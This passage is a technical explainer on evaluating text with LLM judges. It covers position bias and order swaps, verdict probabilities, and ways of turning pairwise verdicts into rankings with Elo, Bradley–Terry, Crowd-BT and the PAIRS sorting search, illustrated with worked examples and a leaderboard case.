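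Forcing a judge to choose can slightly improve its accuracy. When Wang, Zhang and Choi tested judges on RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5% of the time when it had two options, 90.4% when it could also call a tie, and 89.5% when it had five options ranging from "significantly better" for one text to "significantly better" for the other. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 74.2%, 73.2% and 70.0%.

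Every pair in that test had an agreed winner, so a tie could never be the right answer. The researchers also measured how close the judges' graded preferences came to the average human vote on MT-Bench, including pairs on which people disagreed. Here GPT-4o did best with five options (a mean squared error of 0.087, compared with 0.101 for two), while Llama-3.1-8B still did best with two.

Forcing the judge to choose is reasonable when the evaluator needs a winner and expects one text to be better. Judges differ in how readily they call a tie. On three of Yagubyan's 29 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini called a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

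### Reading the verdict

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. An evaluator can simply take the word the judge writes, or look at the probabilities behind it. Liu and colleagues did the latter in PAIRS. They took the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to 1:

P(A is better) = p("A") / (p("A") + p("B"))

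If the model assigns probability 0.54 to "A", 0.36 to "B" and 0.10 to other words, the probability of "A" counting only the two verdicts is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60. The written verdict would be "A" at either 0.60 or 0.99, so reading the probability preserves the difference between a slight preference and a strong one.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested four judges on both scoring and comparing, and found that averaging over the judge's probabilities was more accurate than taking its most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases.

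When a model provider doesn't return these probabilities, the evaluator can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and use the share of verdicts for A. This costs more and gives a coarser number. Either way, a result of 0.60 describes the judge's behaviour. It does not mean that 60% of people would choose A, or that the judge is right 60% of the time.

### Reasoning before the verdict

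If the judge explains its choice before giving a verdict, as in Zheng and colleagues' prompt, the evaluator can inspect the explanation when a verdict looks odd. Writing the explanation may also help the judge work through the two texts. But once the judge has argued for one side, it tends to pick that side with near certainty, so the verdict's probability is much less informative.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested judges with and without a brief explanation. The table shows accuracy when the judges had to choose between two texts, with their probabilities averaged over both orders.

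| Judge | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with explanation | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

The three small judges needed to explain first. Without an explanation, even the specialised judge Prometheus-2-7B did worse than random guessing on MT-Bench. Explaining first lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on one dataset and raised it on the other. The researchers recommend that large judges compare texts without explaining first, but these accuracy figures alone are weak support for that advice.

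Asking for an explanation before the verdict had a clearer effect on GPT-4o's probabilities. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. An evaluator who wants graded preferences therefore has a reason to leave the explanation out. Asking for it after the verdict preserves the probability, but the judge is then justifying a choice it has already made.

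These tests used models from 2024 or earlier and a single prompt for each kind of explanation. They did not cover the much longer reasoning that many current models do before answering, so an evaluator using such a model should test both settings on a sample with human labels.

### Position bias and the order swap

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured it on pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same questions. Most of the early judges favoured the first answer, and only GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts more than 60% of the time when the answers were swapped. The problem persists in some newer models. On 1,120 pairs in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts 25.3% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B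 and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 recent models and found that the first text's share of wins differed from one half by between 0.002 and 0.192, depending on the model.

Telling a judge to avoid position bias does not eliminate it. Wang, Zhang and Choi's prompt included this instruction, but swapping the order of two RewardBench answers still moved the judge's preference between them, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.36 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.09 for GPT-4o.

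The usual remedy is an order swap, where the evaluator asks the judge about the pair in both orders and combines the verdicts. Suppose a judge gives summary A a 0.80 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. The average is 0.60, so A is slightly ahead.

Either order alone would mislead. A probability of 0.80 could mean that A is much better, or that the judge likes whatever comes first. Zhang and colleagues show how two orders separate these explanations, using odds, the probability that A wins divided by the probability that it loses. In the example, A's odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4 when it comes first and 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 when it comes second. If coming first multiplies a text's odds by some factor and coming second divides them by the same factor, then

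odds without position bias = √(4 × 0.67) = 1.63

effect of position = √(4 / 0.67) = 2.45

Odds of 1.63 correspond to a probability of 0.62, close to the simple average. The second result means that a text equal in quality to its rival would win 71% of the time when shown first. The calculation assumes that position has the same effect in both orders. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger assumption that each judge has one fixed position effect. This is a simplification. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the texts are close in quality.

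An evaluator who can make only one call per pair should at least randomise the order of the two responses. Neither system then benefits from its position on average over many prompts, but position bias may still make the verdict on a single pair wrong.

### Averaging the two orders or calling a tie

Zheng and colleagues instead called it a tie when the two orders gave contradictory verdicts. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) reports that developers also use order swaps to produce preference labels for training. The invented pairs below show how calling a tie differs from averaging.

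| P(A is better), A first | P(A is better), A second | Average | Written verdicts | Result with the tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | A, A | A wins |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | A, B | Tie |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.51 | A, B | Tie |

The tie rule treats the second and third pairs alike, whereas averaging recovers a modest preference for A in the second. But the tie rule needs only the written verdicts, and it doesn't name a winner on weak evidence. *JudgeLM* (2023) criticised it as a compromise that doubles the cost without making the judge more reliable. A biased judge also produces many ties under this rule, which can be mistaken for evidence that the texts are equally good.

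Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the difference on RewardBench with judges that could also call a tie. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 56.7% when they combined its written verdicts, and 73.1% when they averaged its probabilities before taking the most likely answer. Every pair had a winner and a tie earned half a point, so the averaged probabilities must have favored the right text more often than not in the contradictory cases. GPT-4o rarely contradicted itself, and its accuracy barely changed (88.1% to 88.4%).

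Picking a winner from the average also raised Llama's mean squared error from 0.240 to 0.265, because it produced a definite winner even when the evidence was weak. Keeping the averaged preference as a number reduced the error to 0.222 with almost the same accuracy. If the ranking method accepts probabilities, it is therefore better to give it the 0.60 than to round that to a win for A.

The results for PAIRS are similar. Liu and colleagues ran a simple version of their search with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging raised Mistral 7B's rank correlation with human judgments of SummEval coherence from 25.6 to 32.9, where 100 is a perfect match. The other eight combinations of judge and dataset gained between 0.2 and 2.5 points, including GPT-3.5-turbo on SummEval, which rose from 36.8 to 38.5.

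Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's small gains to overconfidence. When a judge gives 0.99 in one order and 0.03 in the other, as with the third pair in the table, the average barely favors either text. This explanation is plausible for SummEval, but it doesn't account for the whole pattern, since GPT-3.5 gained 2.5 points on News Room, slightly more than Mistral. Mistral's large improvement on SummEval seems to be the exception, and an evaluator should expect a smaller one.

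### Asking the same question again

A judge can also change its verdict when it sees the same prompt twice, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Yagubyan studied this with 29 pairs of answers to questions about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The two sets of answers were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored each answer separately. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1.0, the default level of randomness.

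For each pair, Yagubyan calculated the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one. If a judge chose A 43 times and B 7 times, the share was 14%. It averaged 13.6% over all pairs and both judges, but varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on 8 of the 29 pairs. On another 8, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one.

Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts to see how often a sample's majority matched the full majority. Averaged across all pairs, one verdict matched 86.6% of the time, three matched about 90%, and it took 11 to reach 95%. Three verdicts were enough to reach 95% on the 14 stable pairs, but the other 15 pairs needed 15 verdicts to reach 90%.

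Lowering the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely words, cut the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the models.

The study covers two small models from one company and only 29 pairs, chosen to be difficult. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so the 13.6% reflects both position bias and random variation, and an evaluator who fixes the order might get a lower figure. The most important limit is that the reference verdict is the judge's own majority verdict, so eleven calls recover what the judge usually decides, which may not be what people would decide.

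An evaluator can avoid wasting calls by asking the judge once in each order at temperature 0 and repeating only the comparisons that come out close or contradictory, instead of calling it 11 times on every pair. If the goal is to rank systems over many prompts, the extra calls may be more useful on new prompts, since random errors in single verdicts tend to average out.

### Order effects in scoring

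An evaluator cannot avoid order effects by switching to direct scoring. A judge scoring a single text with a rubric still chooses from a list of score descriptions, and their order can affect its choice. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models on four datasets. They rearranged a five-point rubric in ten ways so that every score appeared equally often in every place on the list. A judge unaffected by position would choose each place 20% of the time.

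On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the two nearly equally often. The direction of the bias depends on the model, so an evaluator cannot correct it with one rule for all judges.

On prompts with four candidate answers, averaging scores over the rearranged rubrics, instead of using only the usual 1-to-5 order, changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Averaging also improved the match with human scores in 8 of 12 tests and never clearly worsened it.

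Listing several criteria in one prompt created another order effect. In 58 of 60 tests, a criterion's score depended on its position in the list, and the largest shift in average score was 0.80 points on a five-point scale. This is another reason to ask about one criterion at a time.

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Changing the order worked better than repeating the question. Ten calls with the same rubric order achieved only 8% of the improvement in correlation with human judgments that ten different orders did, while three different orders achieved 70%. The judges ran at temperature 0, so repeated calls mostly returned the same answer.

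### One judge and many labellers

RLHF developers collect judgements from people with different tastes. Averaging these judgements reduces the effect of individual mistakes and brings the result closer to what the group prefers. Calling one language model 50 times is like asking one labeller 50 times. Averaging the answers reduces random variation but doesn't remove the model's fixed preferences, including any preference for the text shown first.

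The spread of a judge's verdicts is also a poor substitute for disagreement between people. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two on 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human votes each. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.27 without an explanation and 0.19 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was close to zero.

Replacing a group with one judge can also change whose preferences count. Zhang and colleagues turned SummEval's ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers into pairwise choices, then predicted each person's choices from those of the others. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised accuracy for the experts from 43.7% to 65.3% and lowered it for the crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. The judge's choices were closer to those of the experts, who would have lost most majority votes in this group.

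A second judge model adds some variety. Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same text on only 22 of the 29 pairs, even though both came from OpenAI. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that the judges share, and finding it requires evidence from outside the models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a small set of human labels to estimate this bias and correct the judge's win rates.

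## Turning comparisons into a ranking

Suppose an evaluator has three summaries, A, B and C, of one news article and collects ten verdicts on each pair from a panel of LLM judges. A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and A beats C in 9 of 10. The verdicts put the summaries in the order A, B, C and also indicate how far apart they are. Evaluators usually estimate these gaps by counting wins, updating Elo ratings after every comparison, or fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts at once. The arithmetic is the same when A, B and C are three systems and each verdict concerns a different article.

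### Counting wins

A won 17 of its 20 comparisons, a win rate of 85%. B won 9 (45%) and C won 4 (20%). Calculating these rates requires no statistical model. If a team is deciding whether to replace its current system, the new system's win rate against the current one estimates how often it would do better on a random prompt, as Sood (2026) points out in *From Scores to Signs*. However, a win rate counts a narrow win as much as an overwhelming one.

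With more than two items, a win rate also depends on the opponents. Suppose the evaluator compares A with B 100 times and A wins 80, compares B with C ten times as before, and never compares A with C. B has then won 27 of 110 comparisons (25%) and C has won 3 of 10 (30%). C ranks above B, although B won 7 of their 10 comparisons, because most of B's comparisons were against A, the strongest summary. Comparing every pair equally often prevents this, and win rates then produce the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit.

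### Updating ratings match by match

The Elo system, which comes from chess, takes the strength of the opponent into account. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, used it to rank machine-written profiles of researchers' skills, with five language models as judges. Every item starts with the same rating, R. Before each match, the ratings give an expected result for A, and afterwards A gains or loses points according to how far the actual result differed from it:

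expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

new RA = RA + K × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The constant K, typically between 4 and 32, sets how far one match can move a rating. If A and B both start at 1,000 and K is 32, the expected result is 0.5, so a win for A moves the ratings to 1,016 and 984. A second win adds only 14.5 points to A's rating because A's expected result is now 0.55.

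The final ratings depend on the order of the matches. If A wins eight of ten matches against B, it finishes 98 points ahead when the wins come first and 160 points ahead when the losses come first. Those gaps imply win rates of 64% and 72% for A, although it won 80% of the matches in both cases. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that replaying Chatbot Arena's matches in reverse order changed the models' ratings substantially.

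This design suits chess, because players improve and decline and recent games are better evidence of their current strength, but a finished summary does not change between matches. A smaller K reduces the influence of the latest results, but the ratings then take longer to move away from their starting point. Braun and Forell instead shuffled the matches many times and calculated ratings for each order. This avoids relying on one particular order, but in the example every possible order gives a gap between 98 and 160 points. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of 241 points, and ten matches with K at 32 are too few for the ratings to reach it.

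### Fitting all the verdicts at once

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each item has a fixed strength, so the order of the comparisons does not affect the result. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. At the best fit, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A computer can start from any guess, raise the strength of items that won more often than predicted, lower the others, and repeat until the totals match.

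In the example, the evaluator can set C's strength to 0, since only differences in strength matter. The best-fitting strengths are then 0.84 for B and 2.22 for A. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts them to Elo points.

| Summary | Win rate | Bradley–Terry strength | Elo points above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 2.22 | 385 |
| B | 45% | 0.84 | 146 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The fitted strengths predict that A beats C 90.2% of the time, and A won 90%. A harder test is to predict this result from the other two pairs alone. A's odds against B are 8 to 2, or 4, and B's odds against C are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply, so A's odds against C should be 9.33, a 90.3% chance of winning. Real verdicts may not agree this well. If A had beaten C in only five of ten comparisons, no set of strengths could have matched all three results.

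*Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that LMSYS, the group that ran the voting site, switched from Elo updates to a Bradley–Terry fit because it had the whole history of matches in one place and most of the models did not change. Companies can alter a hosted model without notice, though, so LMSYS began to rate versions of such models separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which means the March version should win 57% of the time. LMSYS had already been averaging Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffled orders of the matches, and these averages were very similar to the Bradley–Terry ratings. The switch mainly improved its estimates of uncertainty, because the spread across shuffles had made the earlier confidence intervals too wide.

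### Ties and soft wins

LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which works with the standard Bradley–Terry formula. But ten ties then give the same fit as five wins and five losses, even though readers may find the two texts equivalent in the first case and disagree sharply in the second.

Tie rates are worth reporting separately for this reason. Sood compared a baseline system with several others on 49 prompts, using the difference between two scores from a small judge, GPT-4.1-nano. The judge scored both answers the same in 12 of 14 comparisons with a clone of the baseline, but in only 2 of 20 with a deliberately unhelpful system. When it favoured one answer, it agreed with the stronger model GPT-5 in 22 of 26 cases.

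If the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, the evaluator can count it as a fraction of a win, called a soft win. Suppose a judge gives A a 0.6 probability of being better than B on each of 100 prompts. A's soft wins add up to 60, which puts A 70 Elo points ahead. If the evaluator instead counted each comparison as a full win for A, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, because a larger gap always makes 100 wins out of 100 more probable.

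The judge's probability of 0.6 may still differ from how often people prefer A. Sood proposes labeling a small sample with a more trusted evaluator, using those labels to learn how often each level of the judge's preference corresponds to a real win, and averaging the corrected probabilities over all the prompts.

An evaluator using a panel of judges faces a similar choice. If four of five judges prefer A, the evaluator can count the majority's preference as one win or enter all five votes. Braun and Forell tried several thresholds for agreement. Four votes out of five give A a full win at a 75% threshold, but a draw if the rule requires unanimity. Entering every vote gives A four wins and one loss, which keeps the dissenting vote in the data.

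### Many comparisons of a few items

Leaderboards and reward models apply the Bradley–Terry formula to very different data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the number of random comparisons needed to estimate the strengths of N items grows at least as fast as N log N. Chatbot Arena has plenty of comparisons, but RLHF preference data typically contain only N/2 for N responses.

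If A beats B in their only match, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite, as it is for any unbroken run of wins. A reward model avoids this by generalising from other pairs, which limits the score it can give to either text. An evaluator with a fixed set of items can instead compare each one more often.

When an item faces opponents of known strength close to its own, the standard error of its estimated strength after n comparisons is roughly 2/√n. The 95% margin of error is about ±215 Elo points after ten comparisons and about ±4 after 26,000. Each of the 232 conference papers in Huang and Zhou's study appeared in about ten comparisons. Evaluators who rank individual texts therefore often have sparse data, more like RLHF's than a public leaderboard's.

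Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because this is enough to pick the best one. An Elo gap also predicts how often one item will beat another, so an evaluator who publishes gaps relies more heavily on the formula being right.

### How certain the ranking is

LMSYS uses the bootstrap to find confidence intervals. In the three-summary example, the evaluator would draw 30 verdicts at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and fit the strengths again. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results for each gap in strength form the confidence interval for that gap.

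Standard large-sample formulas give approximate margins of error for these leads. B leads C by 146 Elo points, plus or minus 208, so the evaluator cannot rule out that C is as good as B or better. A leads B by 239, plus or minus 228, a range that barely excludes zero. With ten times as many verdicts in the same proportions, the margin on B's lead over C would shrink to plus or minus 66.

These calculations treat the verdicts as independent, but verdicts on pairs that share a response are not. Sood formed 111,400 pairs from 480 responses and warned that ordinary confidence intervals would exaggerate the precision. When several verdicts concern the same prompt, the evaluator should resample whole prompts instead of single verdicts. If one judge compares the same three summaries repeatedly, the interval reflects only the judge's random variation, not how the systems would perform on other articles.

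Correcting for a judge's errors adds uncertainty. An evaluator who estimates the correction from a small labelled sample and then treats it as exact will report intervals that are too narrow.

### Judges of different quality

Pooling verdicts from several judges gives a weak judge as much influence as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a number γ for each judge, which measures how sharply that judge distinguishes between items:

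P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(sA − sB)))

With the gap of 2.2 between A and C, a judge prefers A 99% of the time if its γ is 2, 90% if it is 1, 75% if it is 0.5, and 50% if it is 0, which is guessing. The fit estimates every γ together with the strengths, and verdicts from judges with a low γ have less influence on the ranking.

In simulations with judges of unequal quality, the new model's 95% intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. Intervals from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit contained them less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals kept shrinking while the estimates stayed biased.

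Xu and colleagues then had ten LLM judges compare answers from 20 models in Chatbot Arena data. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which they present as a correction. But GPT-4's estimated strength was 0.728 and second-place Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the analysis provides almost no evidence about which was better.

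The method also uses no human labels, so it estimates a judge's reliability only from how well that judge's verdicts fit the pattern across all the judges. If most judges favour long answers, the model will tend to give the highest γ to those that favour them most consistently.

### Ranking without the Bradley–Terry formula

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, start from the probability that each model beats each other model on each prompt, without assuming that a single strength per model explains these probabilities. The evaluator then chooses how to summarise them. One option is the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating the others. Another is the Bradley–Terry score that best approximates the probabilities, even when they do not fit the formula exactly. A third is rank centrality, which scores a model by the share of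 time a rater would spend on it if they kept moving between models and were more likely to move to one that often beats the current one.

In the worked example, all three methods rank A first and C last, but the gaps between the scores differ. The Borda scores are the win rates, which are 85% for A, 45% for B and 20% for C. Under rank centrality, the random walk spends 40% of its time on A, 37% on B and 23% on C, so A and B look almost equal.

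With more models, the order can change too. An increase from 50% to 59% against one opponent adds as much to a Borda score as an increase from 90% to 99% against another. Bradley–Terry scores use log-odds, and on that scale the second increase is more than six times as large. When Frauen and colleagues applied all three definitions to 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts, the rankings were broadly similar, but the Bradley–Terry ranking differed most from the one published by Zheng and colleagues. The right definition depends on the purpose, and an evaluator who wants to know how often a system will win should use the average win probability.

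The method can also combine a few human labels with many model predictions. A machine-learning model predicts the preference for every prompt and pair, using an LLM judge's opinion as one input. The method averages these predictions, then corrects the average using the model's errors on the pairs that people labeled. Errors get more weight when they come from kinds of pair that were unlikely to be labeled. In a simulation with 1,000 prompts, intervals for Borda scores contained the true values 17% of the time without the correction and 94% of the time with it.

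When the simulated preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the flexible method gave less accurate estimates than a method that assumed the model. It did better once the preferences departed from the model.

### A current leaderboard

GDPval-AA, a leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses most of these techniques. Its 220 tasks come from OpenAI's GDPval dataset and cover 44 occupations. One task is to draw a stage plan for a touring band. Models work as agents that can access the web and run code, and they submit finished files. In the first generation of the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

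Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current procedure. For each comparison, the company draws one judge from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge sees the task, the reference files and two anonymous submissions in random order, and decides which submission is better. The company first spreads the comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents, then concentrates on pairs of models with similar ratings, whose results are hardest to predict. This schedule would make win rates misleading, because a strong model mostly meets other strong models and so wins fewer of its comparisons.

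Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges who sometimes pick the wrong item. If a judge reverses the right verdict 10% of the time, an item that deserves to win 90% of its comparisons will win only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would underestimate the gap in strength. Xu and colleagues think Crowd-BT suits LLM judges poorly, because in their view these judges rarely reverse verdicts but vary in how well they detect small differences. Artificial Analysis found that its latest changes to the rating method, including the move to Crowd-BT, shifted the scores but largely preserved the order.

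To fix the scale, the company sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed these leaders:

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,866 | ±26 |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 1,857 | ±25 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | ±27 |
| 8 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,770 | ±23 |

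The first-place model leads the third-place model by ten points, which corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons between them. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin on the difference is about 37 points (√(26² + 27²)), so the ratings are too close to tell which model is better. The first-place model's 96-point lead over the eighth-place model is well outside the margin and corresponds to winning 63% of comparisons.

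The margins do not account for preferences the judges share or a judge's preference for models from its own developer. One of the three judges is a Claude model, and Claude models held four of the top six places. Using a panel limits any one judge's influence, but the ratings alone cannot show whether any bias remains.

### What a single rating leaves out

The GDPval-AA judges decide only which submission better responds to the task, so one model may get its rating from sounder analysis and another from better-looking slides. In AA-Briefcase, a separate test of office work, Artificial Analysis has judges compare analytical quality and presentation separately and checks the required content against a list. It fits a rating for each part, then combines them into a headline score. The separate ratings are more useful to a buyer who needs accurate spreadsheets and doesn't care how they look.

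A rating also hides disagreement. A lead of 70 Elo points means that system A beats system B 60% of the time, but the same lead can arise in different ways. All readers may find the two systems close and lean slightly towards A. Or 60% of readers may always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, in which case choosing A for everyone gives a large minority the system they like less. The split could also run between tasks, with A winning 90% of comparisons on code and 30% on letters.

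An evaluator can check whether results differ between types of task by calculating the win rate for each type, if there are enough comparisons of each. To check whether results differ between readers, the evaluator needs verdicts from the groups of people who will use the system.

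## Comparing fewer pairs, and the problem of circular preferences

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of texts. The 16 summaries of one SummEval article form 120 pairs, which take 240 calls if each pair is judged in both orders, and HANNA's 1,056 stories would form 557,040 pairs. Merge sort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs at most 49 comparisons for 16 texts, or 98 calls with both orders.

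An evaluator can skip some pairs only by assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if the judge prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. LLM judges sometimes prefer C to A instead, which creates a cycle. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often cycles occur and how much they distort the ranking.

### What sorting assumes

Merge sort begins with single texts and joins them into sorted lists of two, then four, then eight, then sixteen. To join two sorted lists, it compares the first text in each, moves the winner to the new list, and repeats this until one list is empty. Joining two lists of eight takes at most 15 of the 64 possible comparisons between them.

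Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the sort starts with A and B, it puts A ahead of B. It then compares A with C, and C wins, so the result is C, A, B. It never compares B with C. Starting with B and C gives A, B, C, and starting with C and A gives B, C, A. Any of the three texts can rank highest, depending only on which pair the sort compares first.

A merge sort won't reveal that a judge's preferences are circular. The winner of each comparison always stays above the loser, so the comparisons the sort makes can never form a cycle, however inconsistent the judge is. An easy check is to run the sort again from a different starting order. A perfectly transitive judge would produce the same ranking both times.

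### How PAIRS searches for an order

Liu and colleagues designed PAIRS to keep most of the savings without letting one uncertain verdict settle the order. They start from the likelihood of a ranking, which is high when the judge tends to prefer the texts near the top to those below them. For the order A, B, C, it is

all-pairs likelihood = P(A beats B) × P(A beats C) × P(B beats C)

The best ranking is the one with the highest likelihood. But this formula needs a verdict on every pair, and no known method can quickly guarantee the best order for a large collection. Liu and colleagues therefore use a shorter version that includes only neighbours in the ranking:

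neighbour likelihood = P(A beats B) × P(B beats C)

The shorter version relies on a milder kind of transitivity, in which the judge's probabilities of preferring A to B and B to C determine its probability of preferring A to C.

Merge sort can be seen as a greedy search for a ranking with a high neighbour likelihood. It takes the more probable winner at each step and never revisits that choice. Liu and colleagues call this version PAIRS-greedy. Their other version, PAIRS-beam, keeps several partial rankings at once. When the judge gives two texts similar probabilities of winning, the search continues with both possible choices. After every step it keeps only the partial rankings with the highest likelihood, up to a limit called the beam size.

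Always trying both choices would be wasteful, so the search drops the less probable one when the judge is confident. It measures uncertainty with entropy, which is highest when the judge gives each text a probability of 0.5. Liu and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 0.6 in their main tests. With natural logarithms, the search then keeps both choices whenever the preferred text's probability is below about 0.71.

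An invented example shows what the beam can do. Suppose earlier merges have produced two sorted lists, one with A ahead of B and the other with C ahead of D, and in each the first text had a 0.8 probability of beating the second. The judge gives A a 0.52 probability of beating C, and D a 0.9 probability of beating A. It also gives C and D each a 0.9 probability of beating B. These preferences contain a cycle, because A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

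The first comparison, A against C, is almost even, so a beam of size two keeps both possible starts.

| Texts placed | Ranking that starts with A | Neighbour likelihood | Ranking that starts with C | Neighbour likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, C | 0.52 | C, D | 0.80 |
| 3 | A, C, D | 0.42 | C, D, A | 0.72 |
| 4 | A, C, D, B | 0.37 | C, D, A, B | 0.58 |

All the later comparisons are clear enough that the search follows only the preferred option. The greedy version would return A, C, D, B after three comparisons, without comparing A with D. Beam search makes that one extra comparison and returns C, D, A, B. Its ranking contradicts only the judge's slight preference for A over C, while the greedy ranking contradicts a strong preference for D over A.

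For large collections, Liu and colleagues first rank a sample of texts, called the anchor set. They then place each remaining text by binary search, comparing it with the middle anchor, then with the middle anchor of the upper or lower half, and so on. With 100 anchors, this takes at most seven comparisons per text, however large the collection is. However, a wrong verdict in the first comparison sends a text to the wrong half of the ranking, and texts that land between the same two anchors are not ranked against each other.

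### What the search saved

Liu and colleagues tested the efficiency of PAIRS by ranking the 16 SummEval summaries of each article for coherence. PAIRS-greedy typically needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo ratings to reach a similar correlation with human judgements. With an order swap, PAIRS generally did better than Elo ratings or win rates based on all 240 comparisons.

The 30% figure probably makes sorting look somewhat better than it is. The Elo ratings came from randomly chosen pairs, while a sort uses each result to choose the next pair. Elo's slow start also put it at a disadvantage. The test did not include a Bradley–Terry fit to well-chosen pairs, which would have been a stronger baseline.

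Whether the beam is worth the extra computation depends on the judge. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it raised the average correlation on SummEval coherence from 0.362 to 0.417. With GPT-4-turbo, the correlation was 0.53 with or without the beam, perhaps because the model's preferences were more transitive and there was little for the beam to correct. On HANNA, with Mistral 7B as the judge, the computation required was as follows.

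| Version | Comparisons | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 9,762 | 0.304 |
| Beam | 24,733 | 0.320 |
| Beam with 100 anchors | 7,571 | 0.293 |

The beam used two and a half times as many comparisons as the greedy version for a small gain. An evaluator with a good judge could reasonably start with the greedy version and use the saved calls for order swaps.

### Counting cycles

To measure a judge's consistency, an evaluator needs groups of three texts in which the judge has compared every pair. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these groups, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

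When the judge has compared every pair, the number of circular triples can be calculated from each text's number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one text beats both of the others. The number of triples without a cycle is therefore found by counting, for each text, the pairs of texts it has beaten, and adding up these counts. The remaining triples are circular. Suppose five texts, which form ten triples, win 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons. The text with four wins has beaten six pairs of texts, and the three texts with two wins have beaten one pair each, so nine triples have no cycle and one is circular.

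Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend turning this count into the coefficient of consistency, a measure from classical statistics:

coefficient of consistency = 1 − cycles found / largest possible number of cycles

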